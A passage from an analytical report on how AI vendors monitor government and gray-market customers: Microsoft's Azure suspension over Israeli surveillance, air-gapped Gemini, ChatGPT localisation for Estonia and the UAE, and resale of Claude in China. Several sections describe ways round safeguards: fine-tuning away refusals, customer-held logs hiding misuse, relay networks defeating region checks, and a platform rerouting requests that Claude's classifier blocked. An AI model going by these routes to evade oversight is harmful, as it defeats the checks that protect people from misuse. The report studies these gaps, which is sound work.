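OpenAI would at least learn that something serious had happened. It could suspend the account based on the alert's category and severity, without reading a prompt. But if the ministry replied that it was testing its own phones, OpenAI would have little to check this against. The ministry decides whether to share its records and could share only the harmless ones. In its published description, OpenAI doesn't say whether refusing to share them counts against a customer.

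A cross-request alert would be an obvious reason for OpenAI to move the ministry to Safety Retention, so that OpenAI staff could read flagged exchanges. OpenAI would give the ministry written notice before the move, but it has not said how serious an alert must be to prompt one.

Anthropic has not said publicly whether it receives even the category of an alert under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. For customers with temporary zero data retention, it states that its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply, and that it may withdraw the arrangement for misuse. If the same is true of the new system, Anthropic could still suspend the ministry after a series of blocked requests. It is less clear how Anthropic would learn of a pattern across requests that its classifiers had each allowed. For Bedrock and Google's cloud, the published descriptions also leave open whether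 the cloud company would act on a Safety Case itself or tell Anthropic.

Some state misuse may not produce an alert. Anthropic's list of signals is not exhaustive, but it includes no form of surveillance. A system that compiles files on government critics, like the one in Mali that Anthropic exposed, may involve no hacking. If Mali's security authorities, rather than their consultant, had held the account and kept the data in their own storage, any alert would have gone to them, and Anthropic would have had no stored conversations to base a public report on.

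A more basic problem with customer-held storage is that the ministry also controls the evidence, and could delete records or withdraw the encryption keys. OpenAI's index should show that a record is missing, but not what it contained, and the company could make intact storage a condition of service. Anthropic's announcement does not explain what happens if its software can no longer read the customer's data.

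The main protection against a customer like this is to reject it at the start. Both companies approve customers for these arrangements individually, so they can turn down a ministry with a record of spying on journalists. Neither publishes detailed criteria, and Anthropic includes the public sector among the industries it consulted. A government that was approved may also behave differently after an election or a coup. And because Anthropic can agree special terms with government customers, outsiders who learned of an alert might not be able to tell whether the ministry had broken its contract.

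Companies that build products on Claude are an intermediate case. Anthropic lets some of them offer zero data retention to their own business customers, and it is working on similar support for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It has not said whether an alert about misuse by one of those customers would go to the product's maker or to the customer. The maker would have a reason to act, but could lose revenue by doing so. An alert sent to the customer could reach whoever is misusing the product.

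Better privacy technology would not help the vendor check whether a ministry's explanation is true. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's team for privacy-preserving infrastructure, discusses tools such as remote attestation, which verifies what software a machine is running. A bank could use such a tool to confirm that the monitoring software does only what the vendor promised. Tetali lists appeals and incidents among the open challenges.

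An independent reviewer trusted by both sides could fill part of the gap by reading flagged exchanges under the customer's confidentiality rules and telling the vendor only whether they broke the usage policy. Neither company's public description includes such a reviewer. Bank regulators play a similar role, because they can inspect a bank's records and ask what it did about an alert. A security ministry may have no such regulator, and its records would disappear after 30 days unless it chose to keep them.

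## State customers whose prompts the vendor cannot read: Azure in Israel and air-gapped Gemini

In September 2025, Microsoft stopped providing some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Journalists had reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Azure to store the phone calls of millions of Palestinians, and Microsoft had found evidence for parts of their account. It did not open any of the ministry's files before deciding, because it had promised customers that it would not.

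Some governments want more separation from a vendor than a promise gives them, so they install its model in their own building, on machines with no outside connection. The vendor then cannot read their prompts remotely, even if its contract allows it to.

### What the journalists found

An Associated Press investigation published in Fortune (2025) found that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI rose in March 2024 to nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The starting level may have been low, so the figure is better evidence of fast growth than of heavy use.

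The Guardian and two partner outlets published more specific allegations in a joint investigation on 6 August 2025. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the military's surveillance arm, Unit 8200, had been moving recordings of Palestinian phone calls to Azure. The journalists drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

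Unit 8200's own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of people the unit considered suspects. With Azure it could store the calls of millions, and sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour". Microsoft engineers worked with the unit to build a separate, customised area of the cloud. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Smaller amounts were in Ireland and Israel. The journalists could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units buy cloud services from Microsoft.

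The Guardian's sources also described using Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted material, which officers could compare with the output of Israel's own AI targeting systems, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). Three intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the unit had used the archive to plan air strikes in Gaza. One officer who had served in the West Bank described searching it for an excuse when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason. Several sources defended the project, saying it had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives.

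### What the terms forbade, and what Azure checks

The ministry bought Azure as an ordinary commercial customer, so its contract included Microsoft's acceptable-use policy and AI code of conduct. Microsoft (2025) summarised these when it first responded to the allegations. Customers must keep AI systems under human oversight and control access to them, and may not use the services in any way that "inflicts harm on individuals or organizations". Microsoft later said that its standard terms also prohibit storing phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

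Microsoft openly sells to defence ministries, although a literal reading of its ban on inflicting harm would rule out much of what an army does. How the policy applies to a military customer therefore depends on Microsoft's interpretation. In this case, Microsoft enforced the narrower rule against mass surveillance. It has not announced any finding that its services helped to select targets for air strikes.

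Microsoft checked how customers used the OpenAI models it sold on Azure in 2025. A content filter classified each prompt and answer and could block material such as violent or hateful text. An abuse monitoring system looked for recurring signs of misuse across requests. Microsoft could keep flagged prompts and answers for up to 30 days so that software or authorised employees could review them.

Customers with sensitive data could apply for *modified abuse monitoring*, which left Microsoft employees with nothing to read afterwards, as did OpenAI's control of the same name. The content filter stayed on, but customers could apply separately to loosen it. In its statements of May and September 2025 and its final summary of the inquiry, Microsoft did not disclose whether the Israeli ministry had either exemption.

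Full monitoring might still have missed the project. Abuse monitoring examines a model's inputs and outputs, so it would not have searched the audio files in storage. The AI work was also routine. A request to translate a call between two cousins looks the same whether a judge approved the wiretap or an army recorded the whole town, so a model has no obvious reason to refuse it. A classifier might flag a call because the speakers discussed violence, but the violation was in how many people the army was recording.

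Volume is a better clue to that kind of misuse, and a cloud company can measure it without reading any customer content, because it bills customers for the storage and AI services they use. Microsoft eventually relied on records of this kind, but only after journalists had told it what to look for.

### Two reviews that never opened the files

Microsoft's first review followed months of employee protests and press reports. The company interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. In May 2025, it announced in an unsigned post that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms. Fortune reported that the post appeared to be Microsoft's first public acknowledgement of its deep involvement in the war.

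Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on government clouds run by other companies. Its finding of "no evidence" was therefore weak.

Nine days after the August investigation appeared, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had studied the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Neither Microsoft nor its advisers opened the ministry's content. Smith reported evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's account, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

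Microsoft went from finding no evidence to finding some in about four months, without gaining access to the customer's data. This was most likely because Microsoft had a precise allegation to check in the second review, with a named unit, a location and a type of file. Smith thanked the Guardian and noted that the newspaper's sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not get itself because of its privacy commitments. Journalists and their sources triggered the enforcement, and Microsoft has not credited any automated monitoring with the discovery.

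Some Microsoft employees may also have known more than they told headquarters. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had clearer indications of the project's purpose than their American colleagues. The source said they knew that the unit had run out of server space and that the files were audio, and "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that senior people at Microsoft worried that some Israeli employees had not been fully open with headquarters. Several of those managing Unit 8200's projects had served in the unit or were still reservists. Interviews are a weak basis for a review if the people who know most have a reason to withhold information.

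Business records also have limits. A bill can show that a customer stored thousands of terabytes in the Netherlands, but not whether the data was phone calls or drone footage. Microsoft dealt with this partly by giving the ministry's representatives a chance to show that their use of the disabled services had complied with the terms, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The company did not publish their answer, but it reported in June 2026 that its factual findings had not changed.

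A vendor can enforce a policy without reading a customer's data by acting on outward signs, and the customer can disclose more if it wants its service back. This is slow, and the signs must be strong enough to justify suspending a government's service. But the vendor has good reason not to read the data. If Microsoft opened an army's files whenever a newspaper made an allegation, hospitals, law firms and other governments could not trust it with theirs.

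### What the cut-off changed

Microsoft made its announcement 50 days after the investigation was published. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of publication, according to an extract from the Guardian's reporting posted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. They were therefore probably gone before Microsoft stopped supplying the project. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

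The suspension covered "specified" subscriptions belonging to one unit, including particular storage and AI services. *Microsoft Took a Step Toward Human Rights Accountability* (2026), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, criticises the company for never explaining exactly which ones. The ministry as a whole remains a customer. In its June summary, Microsoft listed software, professional services, cloud services and AI services, such as language translation, among the services it still provides. It also continues to help protect Israel from cyberattacks.

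The Israeli military first told the journalists that its agreements with companies were legally supervised and that it acted within international law to fight terrorism. After publication, it denied that Microsoft had ever helped it store or process data. That denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's later evidence that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands, unless the military meant only that Microsoft's staff had not handled the data for it.

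Microsoft maintains that its leaders did not know about the surveillance. It describes its relationship with Unit 8200 as cybersecurity work and says its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended only ten minutes of a 2021 meeting with the unit's commander. The leaked documents suggest the relationship was more important than that account implies. In them, Microsoft estimated that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, +972 Magazine reported. Expecting that much revenue does not prove that Microsoft knew what it would store, but it gave the company strong reasons both to ask and to avoid asking.

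Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) called the cut-off an important first step. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and other groups asked Microsoft to review every contract with Israeli authorities and end any relationship in which its services were still contributing to abuses. Some employees and activists want Microsoft to cut all ties with the Israeli military. The organisers of a 2025 protest camp at the company's headquarters repeated that demand a year later, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

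### What has happened since

Microsoft's inquiry later reached beyond Unit 8200. In May 2026, *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reported that investigators had visited the subsidiary and examined how other military units used Azure. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, left that month, as did several managers responsible for governance, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the business. Microsoft announced Haimovich's departure without linking it to the inquiry. The company's final summary of the inquiry does not mention his departure, as Davies and Abraham also point out.

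According to the summary, Microsoft is strengthening its checks before it signs national security contracts and plans to revisit sensitive projects when political circumstances change. Employees can now report concerns anonymously through a new channel. The company is also looking at how it manages staff who hold security clearances from foreign governments. These measures should help Microsoft learn about misuse from its employees, but they include no new way to inspect what a customer stores.

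Customers can also move to a vendor that imposes fewer conditions. Israel chose Amazon and Google in 2021 for Nimbus, its government cloud programme. According to Globes, people in the industry believe that those contracts give the state more freedom over data and make it hard for the companies to withdraw unilaterally. The newspaper also cites estimates that defence units have moved much of their cloud infrastructure to the two companies. The ministry's contract with Microsoft is due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want a smaller one. If these accounts are right, Microsoft lost business by enforcing its terms, and some of the work moved to companies with less power to stop it.

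European regulators may be able to find out more than Microsoft's inquiry did. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre records that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties has complained to Ireland's data protection authority that Microsoft's processing "facilitated war crimes". On 7 December 2026, the campaign groups Ekō and The Rights Forum filed a complaint in the Netherlands. It relies on documents from a Microsoft whistleblower that reportedly link data at a Dutch site to an Israeli government phone app used by Palestinians, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026). EU law lets a data protection authority demand access to personal data, so Microsoft's promise to its customers would not prevent the regulator from examining it. However, the call recordings appear to have left the Netherlands in 2025.

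### Gemini on machines with no outside connection

Google offers its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that customers install on their own premises and can run air-gapped. Meinhardt and colleagues group it with two other disconnected products, Microsoft's Sovereign Private Cloud and Amazon's Top Secret Regions.

Suppose a defence ministry installs an air-gapped copy of Gemini and an intelligence unit uses it to summarise intercepted calls. Requests and answers would travel only between the analysts' computers and a server in the same building. If Google supplied a safety classifier, it would have to run on that server too. Any log of the exchanges would also stay there, and Google would learn of them only if someone at the ministry exported it.

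Gemini's trained refusals would arrive intact. How easily the ministry could remove them depends on how well Google protects the model. Google has a commercial reason to protect it, because a customer that could copy the weights could use Gemini without paying or pass it to a competitor. Encryption can keep the weights unreadable outside approved hardware. But unlike a remote hacker, a state that has the machine in its own building can spend years trying to break that protection.

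Fine-tuning, if the vendor allows it, gives the customer a simpler way to remove a model's refusals. In the experiment described at the start, a few hundred harmful examples were enough to do this to small models. When fine-tuning runs on the vendor's own servers, the vendor can screen the customer's training data and test the resulting model. On an isolated system, it would have to build those checks into the tool it delivers and trust that the customer had not bypassed them.

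Updates are slower as well. When attackers find a new jailbreak, a vendor can change a classifier on its own servers the same day. An air-gapped customer keeps the old version until someone brings in the new one, which the customer may want to test first. The delay matters most if the customer is trying to prevent misuse by its own staff, because a ministry misusing the model on purpose could choose not to install the update.

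| | Azure, as in the Israeli case | Air-gapped installation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and stored files | Microsoft had promised not to open them | The vendor has no connection to them |
| Usage and billing records | Microsoft had its own | The vendor has what the customer or local operator reports |
| Safety classifiers | Microsoft runs and updates them | They run locally, if supplied, and updates arrive by hand |
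| Response to a violation | Microsoft disabled services remotely | The vendor can withhold updates, support and renewal, or go to court |

The second row of the table shows the biggest practical difference. Microsoft never read the ministry's files, but it could compare the journalists' claims with its own storage bills, emails and messages. If Unit 8200 had kept the recordings on an isolated system in Israel, a source could still have spoken to the Guardian, but Microsoft would have had much less evidence to check the story against. The company acknowledged this limit in 2025 when it excluded software on customers' own servers from its review. The same limit would apply to a customer using its disconnected cloud.

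The vendor of an air-gapped system would also struggle to switch off the service, as Microsoft did, because it cannot reach it. It could sell a licence that expires unless someone brings in a new key, but many governments choose these systems so that no foreign company can shut them down. Meinhardt and colleagues list protection against "kill switches" among the benefits of such systems, although they note that many European defence agencies may remain exposed because they depend so heavily on American suppliers. An army can reasonably require this protection, because it cannot build its operations around a tool that might stop working during a war if executives abroad change their minds.

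The people who maintain the machines may still see what the system is for, as some of Microsoft's staff in Israel reportedly did, and they could tell the vendor. But they hold clearances from the customer's government, and secrecy laws may make it a crime to report what they have seen. Microsoft says it follows such laws in every country where it works. Its decision to examine how it manages clearances is therefore at least as relevant to air-gapped products as to Azure, though a company cannot simply instruct employees to break their own country's law.

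Outsiders know little about who has these systems. Meinhardt and colleagues say many installations are classified and give two examples: systems that the company DNeX operates in Malaysia with Google's technology, and Amazon's infrastructure for British intelligence agencies. They do not say which AI models run on either, so neither example shows that a government is using Gemini offline. A journalist investigating such a system would need a source with a clearance, and would probably have no leaked billing records from a foreign data centre to support the source's account.

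## ChatGPT adapted for Estonia and the United Arab Emirates

A government that wants a foreign model to suit its country can ask the developer to adapt and run it, rather than hosting the model itself. OpenAI has done this for secondary schools in Estonia, and in February 2026 it was working on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates.

This work, called localisation, can be as harmless as improving a chatbot's Estonian grammar, but it can also change what a chatbot tells people about their rulers. OpenAI controls the model in both countries, so neither government can remove the model's trained refusals on its own. It is less clear what OpenAI will change at a government's request, and whether users could tell that it had.

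### Four ways to adapt a closed model

The easiest way to adapt the model is to give it written instructions. The developer puts them in a hidden *system message* before every conversation and can, for example, instruct the model to reply in Estonian and to ask a student guiding questions before giving an answer. The model's weights stay the same, and the developer can rewrite the message in minutes.

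With *retrieval*, software searches a collection of local documents, such as textbooks or statutes, and adds relevant passages to the model's prompt. Whoever picks the documents has a lot of influence over the answers. An AI history tutor supplied only with ministry-approved textbooks will tend to repeat the textbooks' account, even if the model learned others in pretraining.

The classifiers that block dangerous requests can also filter content for a single country. Filters suit legal bans because they work even when the model would have answered, but they are imprecise. A filter meant to stop propaganda for a banned party could also block a student's essay on the party's history.

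The developer can also fine-tune the model on examples of the answers it wants, which is a good way to teach a dialect or a teaching style. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to describe a government favourably. Outsiders would find this especially hard to spot, because it involves no hidden message that could leak and no visibly blocked answers. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals too, so the developer needs to test them again afterwards.

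OpenAI has disclosed little about how it localises ChatGPT. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which sets out the company's approach to localisation, says that the Estonian version incorporates local curricula and teaching methods, but does not explain how. For the Emirates, Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, an article for the news site Semafor, describes training the existing model further, because retraining it from scratch would cost too much. A person familiar with the technique at OpenAI said that small adjustments can improve a dialect by making better use of samples already in the pretraining data. OpenAI also mentions adapting its models through system messages. It has not confirmed using retrieval, which would suit a national curriculum, or filters, which would suit a speech law, for localisation.

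### What a country cannot change

In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) reserves the top two levels of authority, root and system, for itself. A ministry that builds its own chatbot would rank third, as a "developer", above the user and guideline levels.

| Rule | Level | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Give no detailed instructions for weapons or other serious harm | Root | Nobody |
| Do not craft messages to shift the political views of a chosen person or group | Root | Nobody |
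| Obey local law, and tell users what was left out | System | OpenAI |
| Present information objectively | User | The developer or the user, by explicit instruction |
| Do not avoid a topic because it is sensitive | Guideline | The developer or the user, even by implication |

Two of OpenAI's examples show how much a developer can control. In one, a developer sets up a maths tutor that gives hints instead of solutions, and the model should keep to this even if a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. In the other, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and it should do so when a user asks for its opinion. OpenAI notes that the user may not know about this instruction. OpenAI generally allows such customisation, although its usage policy forbids some forms of deception. A government with an ordinary developer's powers could therefore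 set a political viewpoint for its chatbot.

OpenAI is stricter about products it offers directly to the public, such as the standard ChatGPT. Localisation may change their language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. OpenAI has also promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in these products.

The protection covers every rule above guideline level, but the rule against avoiding sensitive topics is only a guideline. OpenAI's example is a question about Tiananmen Square. One bad answer changes the subject, and another describes the square as a landmark without mentioning the 1989 massacre. A localised ChatGPT that answered like this would probably still break the objectivity rule, so the gap in the protection is smaller than the ranking suggests.

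The main exception is for local law. If a law requires OpenAI to withhold something, the model must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It must also identify anything it adds. Albergotti gives a hypothetical example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asks about gay rights might get a message that the request violates the law.

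Local law does not override OpenAI's red lines, which also forbid using its models for persecution or large-scale manipulation, or to erode participation in civic life. OpenAI requires that changes made for legal reasons do not undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. A law against criticising the government, for example, would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. A notice would tell users that the model had withheld criticism, but they still couldn't read the criticism itself. OpenAI has to judge when such a law goes too far.

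Some government projects also fall outside the stricter consumer rules. OpenAI encourages organisations that buy ChatGPT subscriptions or build on its API to follow those rules, but doesn't require them to. This appears to include organisations using ChatGPT Edu, the version for schools and universities, and would include a government running a chatbot for civil servants. OpenAI says people can always use the consumer product instead.

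It is unclear whether civil servants would see notices about withheld content. The Model Spec's section on local law requires these notices and mentions no exemption for organisations, but OpenAI's 2026 policy lists them among its consumer commitments. OpenAI has updated the Model Spec twice since October 2025, and the changes summarised in its *Model Release Notes* do not concern localisation.

### The Estonian student pilot

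Estonia's version is part of AI Leap, a national programme that began with teacher training in autumn 2025. Officials considered a ban impractical because students already used chatbots for homework, so they decided to redesign teaching instead, according to Shah (2026) in *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Nearly 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 received free access to specialised chatbots that Estonia developed with OpenAI and Google.

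The main change to ChatGPT is in how it teaches. Scientists from OpenAI and Estonia built the country's approach to self-directed learning into ChatGPT Edu, according to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*. They wanted students to use it to support their learning without relying on it for answers. In experiments in Turkey and the Netherlands, some pupils became so dependent on a chatbot that they did worse without it than classmates who had never used one. The published descriptions of Estonia's version mention no political restrictions.

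By May 2026, ChatGPT Edu had reached more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers in Estonia, according to OpenAI (2026). Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that the share of teachers who had activated their premium AI accounts rose from 59% in December 2025 to 71% in March 2026, and the number using them each week rose from 1,456 to 3,523. These figures don't measure whether students are learning more.

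The University of Tartu is studying how ChatGPT affects students' learning in a large randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI. The researchers combine standardised tests with students' chat logs and track motivation, persistence and learning strategies. According to OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes*, the company helped create the measurement framework, so it is helping to evaluate its own product. However, the trial lets academics outside the company study real conversations, which outsiders can rarely do when a government adopts a model. OpenAI has promised to publish the findings, but no results on learning appear to be public yet.

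Estonia expanded the programme without waiting for them. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *AI Leap Estonia* describes a plan to add vocational schools and new 10th-graders in September 2026, involving 38,000 students and 2,000 teachers. In November, *Estonia AI Leap initiative*, a page from the EU's education information network Eurydice, reported that the expansion covered general and vocational education.

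### The version for the Emirati government

OpenAI first offered partner countries a customised ChatGPT for their citizens in May 2025, when it launched its OpenAI for Countries programme (OpenAI, 2025). The United Arab Emirates became an early partner, and OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that the country would be the first to enable ChatGPT nationwide.

On 6 February 2026, the day OpenAI published its localisation policy, Semafor reported that the company was working on an Emirati version of ChatGPT with G42, an AI group based in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI officials confirmed that they were designing a fine-tuned version for the country's government. Unnamed people familiar with the project said the chatbot would be adapted to the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who had worked on it said the Emirates hoped it would project a political line consistent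 with the monarchy's.

That last claim is about what the customer wanted and doesn't show that OpenAI agreed. The details were still under discussion, and the article says only that the chatbot "may" come with content restrictions. Still, G42 is unlikely to resist the government's wishes, because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the government's national security adviser.

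OpenAI also planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT in the Emirates, with notices to users and adjustments where Emirati law prohibits certain content. The country would therefore have a public version under OpenAI's consumer rules and a government version that could be exempt from some of them.

Since then, OpenAI has introduced local processing in the Emirates and expanded its work with Abu Dhabi, one of the seven emirates. They reached agreements in November after the crown prince met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). The emirate also launched a project to make government machine-readable, according to the Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026). In the first pilot, AI helps with regulatory checks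 on food imports, and officials make the final decisions.

A senior Abu Dhabi official said the partnership began in early 2026 (Essaid, 2026, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*). That matches the timing of Semafor's article, but the projects may be separate. Semafor described a chatbot for the national government, whereas the November agreements are with one emirate, and a model doesn't need to follow a political line to check food imports. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have announced whether it has finished the government chatbot, dropped it or made it part of the Abu Dhabi work.

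### The case for and against political adaptation

OpenAI argues that only a few countries can build the most advanced models, so the others need to adapt existing ones to their laws and values. The global version also reflects its makers' choices, a point The Decoder makes in its headline, *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*. If that is right, refusing to adapt a model imposes one country's assumptions on everyone else.

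Speech laws differ among democracies too. Germany, for example, bans Holocaust denial, which is legal in the United States. If OpenAI ignored every such law, it would have to leave many countries. Their residents might then choose a Chinese model with political censorship, or an open-weight model that follows no local restrictions. An American chatbot could be better than either if it told users when it was withholding something and still refused to help with persecution.

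One argument against adaptation is that people already trust ChatGPT and may mistake an official line for a neutral answer, whereas a state broadcaster's audience knows who is speaking. The legal exception can also become broad, because a ruler who controls the legislature can turn a political preference into a legal requirement, and OpenAI would then be following local law by enforcing it.

Notices about withheld content do not address misleading emphasis. A chatbot could describe a government's economic record in four paragraphs and mention its political prisoners in one sentence at the end. No notice would appear, because the chatbot would have withheld nothing. OpenAI's objectivity rule covers balance as well as accuracy, but users would have to notice the imbalance themselves.

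OpenAI's stated aims and its commercial interest in the Emirates make a pro-government chatbot harder to defend. The company launched OpenAI for Countries to spread what it called "democratic AI", which it said included preventing governments from using AI to amass control. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Altman was seeking a further $50 billion when Albergotti's article appeared.

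Civil servants who ask a ministry's assistant about government policy should expect the ministry's position, as they would from a staff handbook. The same model would be more worrying in a school, because students would use it to learn about their country. The Emirates is in the first group of countries in OpenAI's education programme, which offers localised versions of its tools, but there is no evidence that the government chatbot is meant for schools.

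The critics' fears could come true without OpenAI breaking its rules. Those rules forbid slanting the facts in the public ChatGPT, but they let an organisation set a viewpoint for its own chatbot without necessarily telling users.

### What outside testing could show

Testers could ask the adapted and global versions the same questions in the same language, since a model may answer differently in Arabic and English even if nobody has localised it. The questions would need to cover content that a specific law prohibits, political topics that people may legally discuss, and ordinary harmful requests such as how to make a weapon.

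If OpenAI had adapted the model only to comply with the law, the two versions should give much the same facts except on prohibited content, where a notice should appear each time. If the government had added its political line, answers to political questions that the law allows would also change, probably without notices. Responses to the harmful requests would show whether the model still refused what it was trained to refuse.

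Testers would need to ask each question many times, because a model can respond differently each time. Suppose they asked each version about political prisoners 50 times, and the global version left out an important fact in five answers while the adapted one left it out in 20. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. They could then ask the same question about neighbouring countries to see whether the omissions favoured one government or reflected greater caution about politics in general.

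Such a test could reveal a slant but not its source. An instruction, a set of documents and further training can all produce the same answer, and only OpenAI or its partner could say who asked for the slant. Anyone in the Emirates could run the test on the public ChatGPT, but running it on a government chatbot would require an official's account or an invitation.

In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios covering as many of the Model Spec's rules as possible, along with results for its own models over time. Outsiders could adapt these scenarios to compare a localised version with the global one. In Estonia, the national language institute has begun comparing models on their Estonian, knowledge of local culture and safety. No independent test of the Emirati government version appears to be public.

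## Unauthorised resale of Claude in China

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but the model is popular with Chinese programmers. Many buy access from resellers, who hold accounts in countries where Claude is available and relay their customers' requests. Governments can negotiate with OpenAI for an adapted ChatGPT, whereas these customers deal with resellers Anthropic is trying to shut down. Claude may still answer the customers' requests, but Anthropic often cannot tell who sent them.

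### Who may use Claude

Anthropic's terms forbid use from outside its list of supported countries. Its terms for American schools, for example, make this list part of the contract and require the customer to help verify its identity on request. Companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran already had no access to Anthropic's commercial services when Anthropic tightened its rules in September 2025, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

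Some Chinese companies had been using Claude through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore extended the ban to organisations controlled by companies in unsupported regions, including any organisation more than 50% owned by such companies, directly or indirectly, wherever it operates. A Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore can no longer use Claude, even though Singapore is a supported country. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the rule could affect.

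In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. Techzine reported that a revised privacy policy provided for such checks on individual plans from 8 July but did not apply to business subscriptions.

The usage policy in force since 12 November 2026 forbids unauthorised resale and giving anyone else access that breaks the regional rules. Resale or use from an unsupported region can lead to an identity check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. That month, one user reported passing a review with a Chinese passport but later losing access. Another reported passing on 31 October, then losing the account after a second review on 12 November. Others said they kept using Claude after similar checks. The rules depend on where people live and who owns their company, so a Chinese passport alone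 should not decide the outcome. As of 12 November, Anthropic had not published the total number of checks or closures.

### How the resale market works

Chinese developers call the relays "transfer stations". *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian's article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes a trade split among specialists. Some of them supply accounts. Transfer stations relay customers' requests through those accounts and take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. The customers include students, professors, individual programmers, companies and smaller resellers. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so the rest of the trade can continue when Anthropic shuts down one operator.

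Customers commonly pay one yuan (about 14 US cents) for a dollar's worth of tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. Some pay less. Resellers keep prices low partly by collecting free credits and discounts, and by splitting flat-rate subscriptions among several people. Some of their accounts may have been bought with stolen cards, though nobody knows how many. Qian relays claims from Chinese developers that the cheapest services make their real profit from customers' data. This information comes from public discussions and informal conversations, which are better evidence of how the business works than of how common each practice is.

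The trade also breaks Chinese rules, which require providers of AI services to register and pass a security assessment. Most small operators escape punishment, according to Qian, but the risk increases as the business grows.

Estimates of the market's size are rough. In one office building in Haidian, Beijing's university and technology district, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) repeats a South Korean newspaper's figure of tens of thousands of resellers nationwide without explaining its basis. Singapore used more Claude per person than any other country in April 2026, which may partly reflect relayed Chinese traffic, although the city also has many technology companies.

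Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, cites reports that large companies, including Ant Group and ByteDance, have used overseas entities, cloud services and private network connections to reach Claude. Resellers have also set up front companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business agreements with Anthropic or Amazon, IANS reported.

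China has capable models of its own, including open-weight ones, but academics and engineers told WIRED that they preferred Claude for writing code (*How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, June 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told the magazine that the company uses several evolving detection systems and has worked to disrupt relay networks.

### What still works when Claude answers

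If a relayed request reaches Claude, the model's trained refusals and Anthropic's classifiers still apply. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a platform that gave covert access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries Anthropic does not support, which the report does not name. In May, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The platform's developers, who used resold Claude accounts for their own programming, then set up the platform to use other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse.

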